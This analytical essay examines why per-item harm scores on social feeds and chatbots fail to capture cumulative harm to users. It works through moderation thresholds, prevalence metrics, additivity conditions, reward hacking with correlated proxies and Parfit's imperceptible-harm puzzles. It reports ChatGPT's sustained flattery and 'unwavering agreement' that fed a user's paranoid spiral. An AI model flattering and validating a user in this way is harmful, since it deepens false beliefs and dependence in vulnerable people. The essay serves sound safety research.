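# When per-item harm scores fail to predict harm to the person receiving them

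## What is scored, and what is the score meant to prevent?

Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots try to prevent harm mostly one item at a time, where an item is a single output shown to a person, such as a post, a video or a chatbot reply. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories, gives each item an item harm score, which is a number or label for how harmful it is. Companies block items with high scores, show them to fewer people, or train their chatbots to stop producing them. These safeguards exist to protect the user, and a regular user receives hundreds or thousands of items. The outcome is the user's later state (loneliness, dependence, false belief, distress, injury) compared with what it would otherwise have been, and it can be bad even if every item had a low score.

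Molly Russell, a schoolgirl from north London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram. According to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Molly’s inquest*, 2,100 of them, or eleven to twelve a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Leigh Day, the family's lawyers, report in *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* that Elizabeth Lagone, head of health and wellbeing at Instagram's owner, Meta, told the inquest she believed the vast majority of the posts were safe. The Independent reported that she conceded that two of the posts shown in court broke Instagram's rules, but on Meta's account nearly every post in the feed followed them.

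Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent around three weeks in 2025 spiralling into paranoia in conversation with ChatGPT, and broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). Much of what ChatGPT wrote to him was agreement and praise. A reply that agrees with the user or tells him he is special contains no threats, slurs or instructions for hurting anyone, and it looks polite when read on its own.

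### From a written rule to a removed post

Item scoring starts with a written policy, such as a rule against hate speech. Human reviewers read posts and mark which rule each one breaks, and the company trains classifiers on those labels, as Meta describes in *How technology helps prioritize review*. A classifier then estimates the probability that a new post breaks the rule. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer.

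That second system needs a threshold. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a platform that automatically removes anything scoring above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. A lower threshold catches more hate speech but also flags more innocent posts. When a harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose one message in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous messages while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it will flag about one dangerous message and a hundred harmless ones.

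The labels are also inconsistent. Clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a classifier that perfectly reproduced one clinician's judgement would still disagree with another about a quarter of the time.

On a feed, the harm score has to share the work with a ranking system whose main job is something else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes the usual design: the platform narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each, and sorts them by that prediction. X, formerly Twitter, published a version of its code in May 2026 in which the score of post $i$ for user $u$ is

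$$\text{score}(i,u)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid i,u),$$

where $a$ runs over actions such as liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post, $P$ is the predicted probability of each action, and $w_a$ is its weight. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like and −20 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a report scores 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 and sinks.

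X therefore accounts for harm first through these predicted complaints, and again after ranking, when a filter removes spam, violence and gore. Other platforms use a hate-speech score in the ranking itself to demote posts. How far Meta demotes a post depends partly on how confident the prediction is and how often the poster has broken the rules before, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*.

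X's model takes the user's history into account but scores each candidate post without reference to the others, so that scores stay consistent and X can store and reuse them. A later step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. Apart from that, a bleak post gets the same score whether the posts around it are about football or equally bleak.

Chatbot companies also run classifiers over replies. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training. Researchers use similar classifiers to study past conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. They had a language model rate from 0 to 10 how well each message, read with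 the three before it, fitted descriptions such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They usually counted a rating of 7 as a match but required 9 for descriptions that concerned harm, accepting more misses to reduce false positives.

### Training a chatbot on the score

Blocking happens after the model has written its reply, but companies also build the harm score into training. OpenAI's safe-completion method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, is a well-documented example. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) developed it for GPT-5 because earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the request rather than the answer. OpenAI's older model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound at a distance when the question was neutrally worded, but refused outright when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

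Safe-completion training moves the judgement to the output. During reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training strengthens whatever earns reward, two grading models receive the user's prompt and the chatbot's final response. One grades safety, $s$, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the written policy to 1 for full compliance, with borderline cases in between. The other grades helpfulness, $h$, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

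$$r = h \cdot s.$$

An excellent answer that clearly breaks the policy scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a refusal that points the user to something useful might score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the model learns to help as far as the policy allows.

Yuan and colleagues use a four-level severity scale only afterwards, to test the finished models. Another grader, which is not given the policy, rates the harmfulness of each response as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe replies from GPT-5's reasoning version rated moderate or high, against 42.7% for o3. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but in a controlled comparison that varied only the safety training, failures across the general test prompts also shifted towards lower severity.

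This is an item-level objective, a target that refers to single items. The helpfulness grade includes support for the user's "underlying well-being", but the grader has to infer that from the text of one reply. An outcome-level objective would refer to the person's later state, which neither $h$ nor $s$ records.

### Counting views

Once a platform can label items, it can also ask how much harmful material reaches people overall. The standard answer is prevalence, the share of all item views that are views of violating items. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write Pinterest's version for a given day as

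$$\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j},$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views item $j$ received and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. If 20 of every 10,000 views land on violating posts, prevalence is 0.20%, the worked example in Meta's *Prevalence*. It makes no difference whether those 20 views went to one post or to twenty.

Platforms can't label every view, so they label a sample and extrapolate. Pinterest uses its existing harm scores to sample risky items more often, then weights each sampled item to correct for this. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of between 6 and 11.4 for the same labelling budget. Labelling errors can still distort the estimate when harms are rare. If the labeller catches 92% of violations and wrongly flags 0.12% of clean views, a true prevalence of 0.20% would show up as about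 0.30%, and about 40% of the apparent violations would be mistakes. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for correcting such errors, but Pinterest prefers to report the uncorrected estimate and monitor the error rates separately.

Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) says that prevalence "gives the best answer" to anyone asking how safe the platform is. This claim depends on Meta's stated assumption that the impact of violating content is proportional to the number of times people view it. If 100 people each see 100 posts, and 20 of those 10,000 views are of violating posts, prevalence is 0.20% whether 20 people saw one violation each or one person saw all 20. The two cases do equal harm if harm is additive, meaning that it equals the sum of fixed contributions from each item, but there is no obvious reason to expect harm to be additive. The two cases differ in exposure, meaning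 which items a person received, how often and in what order.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT differ greatly depending on whether they count messages or people. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.03% of messages, but 0.15% of the people active in a given week, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some gap is inevitable, since one flagged message among many is enough to count the user. Even the larger figure only counts people who show signs of attachment and does not measure how they fare.

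### Measuring what happens to the person

A feed harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been otherwise. If $Y_u(e)$ is how badly off person $u$ is after exposure $e$, and $e'$ is what they would have received instead, the harm is $Y_u(e)-Y_u(e')$. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person. The harm also depends on the choice of $e'$, because someone who did not spend the evening with a chatbot might have phoned a friend or sat alone.

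Researchers measure the difference in roughly three ways. The cheapest is a questionnaire scale, a fixed set of questions about something like loneliness or depression that people answer before and after a period of use. On its own, it records a change without showing the cause. In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits through a month of daily use. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Heavy use may have hurt them, but people who are already struggling may also use chatbots more.

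A randomised trial deals with that by assigning exposure at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. Such trials can show a benefit, as in one cited by Moore and colleagues, where a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders compared with a waiting list. But trials tend to be short, and the average effect they estimate can hide a few people who got much worse. To measure slow effects, a platform can withhold a new feature or ranking change from a random control group for months or years while everyone else gets it. This works only if the company measures something closer to well-being than time spent in the app.

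Item scores do have practical advantages. Automated labelling cut Pinterest's cost per thousand labels by about 95% and shortened the wait from days or weeks to less than one day. Each label comes with a short reason, which a moderator can check against the policy. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's software often removes violations before anyone sees them. A loneliness survey six months later comes too late to protect the person who fills it in. It is also unclear how a platform would use such a survey to choose the next post, because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out, there is no good way to connect such a small decision to its long-term effect.

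### How a low score and a bad outcome can go together

The simplest explanation is detection error, where the classifier misses an item it was built to catch. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content its filters should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company's remedy was to adjust the thresholds.

A classifier can also work as built but score a property other than the one that causes harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the Brooks transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed in its research with MIT. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness, Futurism reported. A hate-speech filter has no reason to flag either property. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy, meaning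 flattery and agreement, in more than 80% of chatbot messages across their 19 users. Neither analysis includes users who came to no harm. If ChatGPT agrees with them just as often, a sycophancy score would not identify the people in danger. Still, sycophancy is visible in single replies, so a better per-item score could in principle fix the problem. OpenAI has since partly corrected what it measures, adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025.

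A structural failure has no such fix, because the harm depends on the set of items, their order or the person receiving them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a certain office closes. The answer is harmless unless the same user wrote the week before about wanting to hurt the people who work there. A classifier that takes only the answer as input must give it the same score in both cases, however it is trained. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this kind of case and proposes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. With this added context, safe responses in OpenAI's tests across conversations improved by 52% where the danger was to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Harm can also build up from many items that would each do no noticeable damage alone, which is the worry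 behind research on body-image posts on Instagram.

The Russell case could be either a wrong target or a structural failure. Meta changed Instagram's content policies after her death, which makes sense if each of those 2,100 posts did some damage and the old rules allowed them by mistake. But perhaps one such post is harmless to most people, or even a comfort, and the danger lay in receiving a dozen a day. An expert witness, Dr Venugopal, told the inquest that the material Russell was looking at was not safe. Lagone maintained that nearly all the posts were. They can both be right if he meant the material as a whole and she meant individual posts. The inquest could not determine which explanation was correct, because it could not observe the same girl with a different feed.

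## When do item scores add up to the harm a person suffers?

Whether a score for single posts could have shown how much danger Molly Russell was in depends on how the effects of separate posts combine. A company that pushes down the total item score can count on pushing down the harm to the person when five conditions hold:

1. The score measures the property that does the harm.
2. The contributions of separate items add.
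3. The contributions are the same for everyone, or the company knows them for each person.
4. Receiving an item does not change how sensitive the person is to later items, or which items they choose next.
5. Removing an item does not change what fills its place.

Together they imply that a person who receives the set of items $S$ suffers harm

$$H(S)=v\sum_{i\in S}s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $v$ is a positive number that converts score into harm. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary. A company that breaks one of them may still do some good, but it can't tell that from the scores.

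### What goes wrong without each condition

A sum of item scores measures harm only if an item with twice the score does twice the harm. Many classifiers instead estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. A post with a 90% chance of being mildly rude then scores higher than one with a 30% chance of encouraging suicide, and the sum reflects the classifier's confidence rather than the harm. Ratings of how unpleasant an item looks have a similar problem. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) describes an experiment in which people rated bloody pictures as less negative if they believed the pictures came from Hollywood. The paper points out that a rating of the picture does not measure how distressed the viewer was afterwards.

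Economists call the second condition additive separability. If an apple is worth 5 to you and a hat is worth 7, the two together are worth 12, because owning a hat doesn't change what an apple is worth. The values of a left shoe and a right shoe don't add up this way, because each is worth little without the other. The economist Gerard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013, first published in 1960), worked out when a sum is possible. Roughly, if a feed has at least three slots that matter, harm is a sum on some scale when the ranking of different ways to fill any group of slots never depends on what is in the others. The scale may have to change first. For example, harms that multiply become sums once you take logarithms. But if a dieting video is worse for someone than a sad song only when the other posts are also about dieting, no scale will turn the harm into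 a sum.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) makes the same point with an everyday example. Whether you would get more out of spending the afternoon on a strenuous walk or with a book depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer.

Some differences between people don't change which feed is least harmful. If every item hurts Ana twice as much as it hurts Ben, the least harmful feed for Ben is also the least harmful for Ana, and the company only misjudges how badly off she is. But if dieting videos hurt Ana and war reports hurt Ben, no common score can rank feeds correctly for both. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no change for the rest. These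 are correlations, but if even part of the pattern is causal, the effects differ between people in sign as well as size.

The fourth condition is that an item doesn't change the person's sensitivity to later items or their later choices. Suppose each of ten items scores 0.04 and makes the person 10% more sensitive to the next. The total harm is about 0.64, not 0.40. Some evidence suggests that distressing news can make people more sensitive to later news. After the Boston Marathon bombing, Holman and colleagues found more acute stress among people who had watched earlier disasters live in the media. In a study that followed Americans through several tragedies, heavier media exposure predicted more distress and worry, which predicted more exposure and distress at the next tragedy. Here, later choices changed as well as sensitivity. The researchers adjusted for earlier mental health problems,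 but a survey can't rule out every other reason why some people both watch more and suffer more.

Recommender engineers have had to deal with the fifth condition for practical reasons. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, wanted to choose the list of videos on YouTube's homepage for its long-term effect on engagement. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so they looked for assumptions under which the value of a list splits into values for single videos. They needed two: the user watches at most one video from each list, and both the user's engagement and their later state depend only on the video they watch. The long-term value of showing list $A$ to a user in state $x$ is then

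$$Q(x,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid x,A)\,\bar Q(x,i),$$

where $\bar Q(x,i)$ is the value of watching video $i$ and $P(i\mid x,A)$ is the chance that the user picks it from that list. The values $\bar Q$ belong to single videos, but the probabilities depend on the whole list.

The same algebra applies to harm. Suppose a list has three equally tempting videos, with long-term harms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the user always picks one. The expected harm is 0.3, of which the worst video contributes 0.2. If the company deletes that video, the user picks between the other two, and the expected harm is 0.15, not the 0.1 left by subtracting 0.2. If the company replaces it with another video at 0.3, the expected harm is 0.2. A company that rescores the new list will notice that harm fell by less than 0.2. It won't notice the harm if the user leaves the list for another app where nobody scores the videos for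 harm.

### Why a threshold needs more than a sum

Even if all five conditions hold, blocking items above a threshold does not minimise the sum of their scores. A filter that blocks everything above 0.3 guarantees only that the $n$ items a person sees have a total score of at most $0.3n$. It would block none of the posts for someone who sees 300 a day at 0.1 each, a total of 30, but would fully protect someone whose only harmful post scores 0.5. To limit a person's total score, a company would have to keep a running total for that person.

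A threshold on the harm score also leaves out an item's benefit to the user. If benefits add up as harms do, the best feed includes an item whenever its benefit $w_i$ exceeds its harm $v s_i$. This rule reduces to a single cut-off on the harm score only if every item has about the same benefit. A war photograph and a staged gory prank may have similar harm scores, but most people would want to treat them differently.

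A threshold makes sense when nearly all the harm comes from a few items that score far above it and have little value. This is plausible for bomb-making instructions but much less so for flattery, most of which is mild.

### Ten mild items on one theme

The trouble gets worse once items interact. A simple model adds a charge for every pair of items on the same distressing theme:

$$H=v\Big[\sum_i s_i+b\times(\text{number of same-theme pairs})\Big].$$

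Here $v$ is the person's sensitivity and $b$ is the strength of the interaction. With the invented values $v=1$ and $b=0.02$, we can compare two feeds of ten items. Feed X has one item that scores 0.5 and nine neutral ones that score 0. Feed Y has ten items on one theme, such as hopelessness, and each scores 0.04.

| | Feed X | Feed Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total item score | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Same-theme pairs | 0 | 45 |
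| Harm | 0.5 | 0.4 + 45 × 0.02 = 1.3 |
| Harm after a filter at 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

Feed Y has a lower total score than Feed X but does more than twice as much harm. The filter removes all the harm from Feed X but lets through every item in Feed Y.

Each interaction adds only half of one item's own score, but ten items make 45 pairs, and the pairs account for 0.9 of the 1.3. With $n$ themed items, the harm is $0.04n+0.01n(n-1)$. The first item adds 0.04, the tenth adds 0.22, and the fifteenth adds 0.32, which is more than the filter is meant to allow, although that item still scores 0.04.

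A fixed score per item can be correct for only one number of themed items, and people receive different numbers. If the company raised the score to 0.13, the ten items in Feed Y would add up to the correct 1.3, but a single themed item would count as 0.13 when it does 0.04 of harm, and twenty would count as 2.6 when they do 4.6. An experiment that shows each volunteer only one item can't detect $b$, however many volunteers it has.

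Splitting the feed between unrelated themes reduces the harm. If five of the ten items were about hopelessness and five about an unrelated distressing theme, the total score would still be 0.4, but 20 pairs would share a theme instead of 45, so the harm would be 0.8.

Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot version of Feed Y. Someone keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the chatbot keeps validating the same account, and the person may find it harder to consider alternatives.

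The model is crude because it treats two items ten months apart the same as two items ten minutes apart, ignores the order of the items, and sets no upper limit on harm. More importantly, $b$ could be zero or negative, and we can only find out from evidence.

### Harm that grows faster or more slowly than the sum

Mathematicians classify these cases by comparing what an extra item does when added to a small set and to a larger one. Let $A$ be a set of items, $B$ a larger set that contains all of $A$, and $i$ an item in neither. Harm is supermodular if, for every such choice,

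$$H(B\cup\{i\})-H(B)\;\ge\;H(A\cup\{i\})-H(A),$$

so that each new item does at least as much damage when the person has already received more. It is submodular if the inequality always runs the other way. An additive function is both at once, with the two sides always equal. Economists would call the items complements in the supermodular case, like the two shoes, and substitutes in the submodular one. With a positive $b$, the pair model is supermodular.

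Whether harm is submodular or supermodular determines whether a total score overstates or understates it. Suppose each score equals the harm the item would do on its own. If harm is submodular, the total is an upper limit, so a low total means little harm. If harm is supermodular, the total is only a lower limit, and the harm can be serious even when the total is low. Harm from real feeds may be neither, with some combinations of items doing more harm than the sum of their scores and others doing less.

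The best-known reason for slower growth is habituation. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* defines affective habituation as a progressive decrease in someone's reactions to a stimulus they encounter repeatedly over a fairly short time. Repeating a statement can also have a diminishing effect on belief. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 in another, then asked a week later how true the statements seemed. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so each extra showing added less than the one before. In the first experiment, with a final sample of 51 people, repeated statements averaged 4.49 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.76 for new ones.

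If the harm from the themed items in Feed Y followed a logarithmic curve such as $0.04\log_2(1+n)$, which gives 0.04 for one item, ten of them would cause about 0.14 of harm, roughly a third of their total score. A company that trusted the total would remove more than it needed to. Sometimes another distressing item may even help. Therapists treat phobias by repeatedly exposing patients to what they fear, at gradually increasing intensity, until the fear subsides. A filter that scored each step of that treatment separately would block the later, more intense steps first.

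Repetition can also make reactions stronger (sensitisation). *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* describes laboratory systems in which animals habituate to a gentle touch and become sensitised to a forceful one. If people reacted to posts in the same way, a series of mild items would do less harm than the sum of their scores, and a series of severe items would do more. This is the opposite of what the pair model assumes for Feed Y. But animal reflexes are weak evidence of how someone responds to a hundred posts about hopelessness. For repeated scenes of catastrophe, *The Impact of Perceptual Adaptation and Real Exposure to Catastrophic Events* treats both blunted reactions and heightened vigilance as plausible.

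The answer may also depend on which outcome one means. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai and colleagues (2023) texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing as they went about their lives. After 15 days, the participants rated those acts as less unethical than acts they had not read about before. Repeated headlines also made them less angry, according to Vanderbilt University (2023). Because of this habituation, the sum of item scores overstates the harm if harm means distress, but the fading anger is part of the harm if it means that people stop minding wrongdoing.

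### Predicting harm and reducing it

A total score can violate several of the five conditions and still predict quite well who is doing badly. Suppose that on some platform today, people who get many high-scoring posts also tend to get long runs of mild posts on the same theme. The total score will then track harm closely, because feeds with many high-scoring posts also tend to have many pairs of posts on the same theme.

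Suppose the company starts to minimise the total. It replaces high scorers with the lowest-scoring posts that the user is still likely to click on, and for some users these will be more posts on the same theme. If a feed has nineteen themed posts at 0.04 and one unrelated post at 0.31, swapping the unrelated post for a twentieth themed one lowers the total score from 1.07 to 0.80 but raises the harm from 4.49 to 4.60. Medical statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. The correlation held in the feeds people had before anyone optimised the score.

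Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking, in which a system does well on its stated target and badly on the real one, around this change. They start with a base policy, meaning the behaviour the designer has in mind when choosing the target. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true goal in the situations the base policy produces:

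$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{base}}(\tilde R,R)=r>0,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $R$ the true one. Hacking occurs when optimising $\tilde R$ leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When everyone drives normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. When the cars learned to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and total journey time got worse than it had been at the start.

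A strong initial correlation does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured the correlation in four simulated environments where systems had hacked their rewards, and found it negative in only one. It was somewhat weaker after training than early on, but still high. Hacking also does not require interactions between items. Laidlaw and colleagues define the true reward as a sum over steps, so a company could fully satisfy the additivity condition and still go wrong by over-optimizing a score that only correlates with harm.

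Their remedy is to optimise the proxy while penalising departures from the base policy. They prove that this guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward if the penalty is heavy enough, and that a weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty. In their experiments, penalising changes in the situations the system ended up in worked better than penalising changes in its individual actions. For a feed, that would mean tracking changes in the mix of feeds people receive, as well as how each post ranks. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the system against the worst proxy consistent with a given correlation, which improved its worst-case results. Both methods need a value for the correlation $r$, which a company can estimate only by measuring outcomes for some of its users.

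A score can also predict an outcome that the scored items did nothing to cause. People who are already frightened may seek out frightening posts, so their totals will be high, but removing the posts may do nothing for the fear. Such a score is still useful for finding people who might want help. Conversely, instructions for making a poison are worth blocking even though they are so rare that blocking them would barely change any statistic about how users fare.

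### Scoring each item in context

Defenders of item scoring have a good reply to much of this, which is to score each item given the person and everything they have already received. If $h$ is the history so far and $h\cdot i$ is that history with item $i$ added, define the score for person $u$ as

$$s(i\mid h,u)=H_u(h\cdot i)-H_u(h).$$

These scores add up to exactly the total harm done over a whole sequence, because the intermediate terms cancel. This is true however complicated the interactions are. In Feed Y, the scores would be 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and so on up to 0.22, which add up to 1.3.

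*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this in reinforcement learning, where researchers have long asked whether every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. If someone's preferences over histories satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, a reward that depends on the history always exists, but one that depends only on the latest step exists only under an extra condition. For feeds, the condition is that adding the same post to the front of two feeds leaves the gap in harm between them unchanged, or shrinks it by a factor that depends only on that post.

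Feed Y fails this test. Nine themed posts do 1.08 of harm and nine neutral ones do none, a gap of 1.08. Adding one themed post to the start of each sequence raises the harms to 1.30 and 0.04, a gap of 1.26. Because the gap grows, no history-free score can match these harms, even with discounting. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) had already shown that there are tasks no reward of that kind can express.

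Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin preserve additivity in much the same way. They add up moments of experience instead of activities, and require the measure of each moment to include every effect of what came before. The value of the afternoon walk is then whatever the person feels while walking, which can change if their legs are already tired.

The reply is correct, but accepting it means losing most of what made item scores attractive, because the score no longer describes the item. Ten identical posts get ten different scores, and the highest goes to whichever came last. A company can't score a post once and reuse the result, as X does, or publish a list of what is harmful. Bowling and colleagues note that no limited system may be able to compute a history-dependent reward, since in general that requires a complete memory of the past. In practice a company would have to work from a summary,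 which means building a detailed profile of each user, and Li and colleagues count growing personal profiles among the things that can harm people.

Scoring items in context doesn't fix the threshold either. The highest contextual score in Feed Y is 0.22, so a filter at 0.3 still lets all ten items through. If the theme continues, the first item the filter blocks is the fifteenth, by which time the harm has reached 2.38.

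Today's context-aware scores measure less than the formula does. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has raters judge how likely a reply is to harm a particular user on a scale from 1 to 7. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt would score a 7. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies a similar idea to real conversations from four countries. A language model rates the same reply twice, once without context and once with a profile built from what the user has disclosed. This accounts for differences between people, provided the profile is accurate. But the model is told to rate only the last reply, so its score doesn't measure what that reply adds to the effect of earlier ones. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because no sampled reply was unacceptable. Their warning also covers tests that include several turns of conversation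 but label only the final answer.

An item may also do only 0.01 of harm immediately but double the person's sensitivity to whatever comes next. Its contextual score is 0.01, and the formula attributes the rest of the harm to later items, when it may be too late to avoid it. To flag the item in time, the score would have to include expected later harm, as $\bar Q$ includes later engagement on YouTube. Expected later harm depends on what the system will show next, so a post's score would change whenever the company changed its ranking.

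Finally, harm that builds up over many replies is harder to label than harm in a single reply. A clinician can read one chatbot reply and say whether it is cruel or reckless. But researchers would have to follow people over time, some of whom received the two-hundredth kind reply and some of whom did not, to find out what that reply adds to a person's dependence.

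## Can items that each pass the filter do harm when seen many times?

A feed may harm the person who reads it even if every post in it passes moderation. The feed would be harmless if each post added exactly zero harm, given everything the person had already seen, but nobody checks posts that closely. A moderator who passes a bleak post means that it does no harm worth noticing, and many unnoticeable harms may add up to a noticeable one. Harm that builds up in this way is called cumulative harm.

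### Torturers who hurt nobody noticeably

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined whether unnoticeable effects are harmless in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example of the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every victim starts the day in mild pain, and every torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference that a single turn makes, but by the end they are all in severe pain. If an act can't be wrong when its effects are imperceptible, these torturers never did anything wrong, a conclusion Parfit calls absurd.

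The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days, because of what they do together.

A company that runs a feed is like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, leaving intentions aside, because it picks the whole series of posts that one user sees. The people who write the posts are more like the Harmless Torturers, because each of them adds one post to many people's feeds. A writer's post may have made no noticeable difference to anyone, but the company can't conclude from this that the feed made none.

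One reply is that a pain can't get worse unless the person notices. Parfit tests this with a case where a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand wounded, thirsty men share it equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once each man has a tenth of a pint, he can't notice the difference another thousandth makes. If unnoticed relief is no relief, each further pint leaves the men as thirsty as before. After 900 more pints, a man who drinks a full pint would be as thirsty as one who drinks a tenth of a pint.

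To avoid this conclusion, we have to give up one of two assumptions. Parfit gives up the assumption that people notice every change in their pain. He thinks someone can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. The alternative is to give up the assumption that "at least as bad as" is transitive. If it is transitive, then whenever C is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as A, C is at least as bad as A. Without transitivity, the thousand turns could make the pain much worse even though no single turn made it worse. A company that scores harm with numbers has already accepted Parfit's answer, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. If each turn added zero to the victim's score, the scores could not show that the pain had become much worse.

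If each post does only a tiny amount of harm, experiments on single posts will usually miss it. Suppose a hundred posts each worsen people's mood by 0.004 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much mood normally varies between people), and these effects add up to 0.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$, a trial needs about $16/d^2$ people in each of two groups. Testing the whole series of posts would take 100 people per group, but testing one post would take a million. A company could therefore test each of the hundred posts on thousands of people and find no effect, even though the feed as a whole is harmful.

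### Why stop here?

Parfit's victims gain nothing from the turns of the switch, whereas most posts offer the user something, if only a moment's interest. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which every step brings a benefit. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one, for which he gets $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so turning it up seems sensible every time. If he always does so, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

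White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, illustrates the same problem with a doughnut shop he passes on his way to the train. One more doughnut makes practically no difference to his health or weight, however many he has already eaten. The same is true of watching one more video before bed.

The usual advice to Quinn's self-torturer is to choose a stopping point in advance, such as setting 300, and stick to it. White objects that this advice can't explain what went wrong if the man never made a plan and kept going to 1,000. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman say the mistake lies in the whole pattern of choices and that no single step has to be irrational. White argues that we should judge each step by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the man adopted one.

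There can be good reason to limit repeated posts even though the exact number is arbitrary. If a company shows people at most ten dieting videos a day, a critic can fairly point out that the eleventh is no worse than the tenth. But that objection would rule out every possible limit, including a limit of a thousand.

Parfit's and Quinn's cases show that a filter that judges each item against a threshold can miss harm that builds up, but item scores can still be used to catch it. If every turn of the dial has a score of 1, the total equals the dial's position, and a company that kept a running total could stop in time. Cumulative harm is therefore not always a structural failure. Both philosophers also stipulate that the pain builds up. People might get used to bleak posts instead, so we need evidence to know whether a real feed works like the dial.

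### Body-focused posts on Instagram

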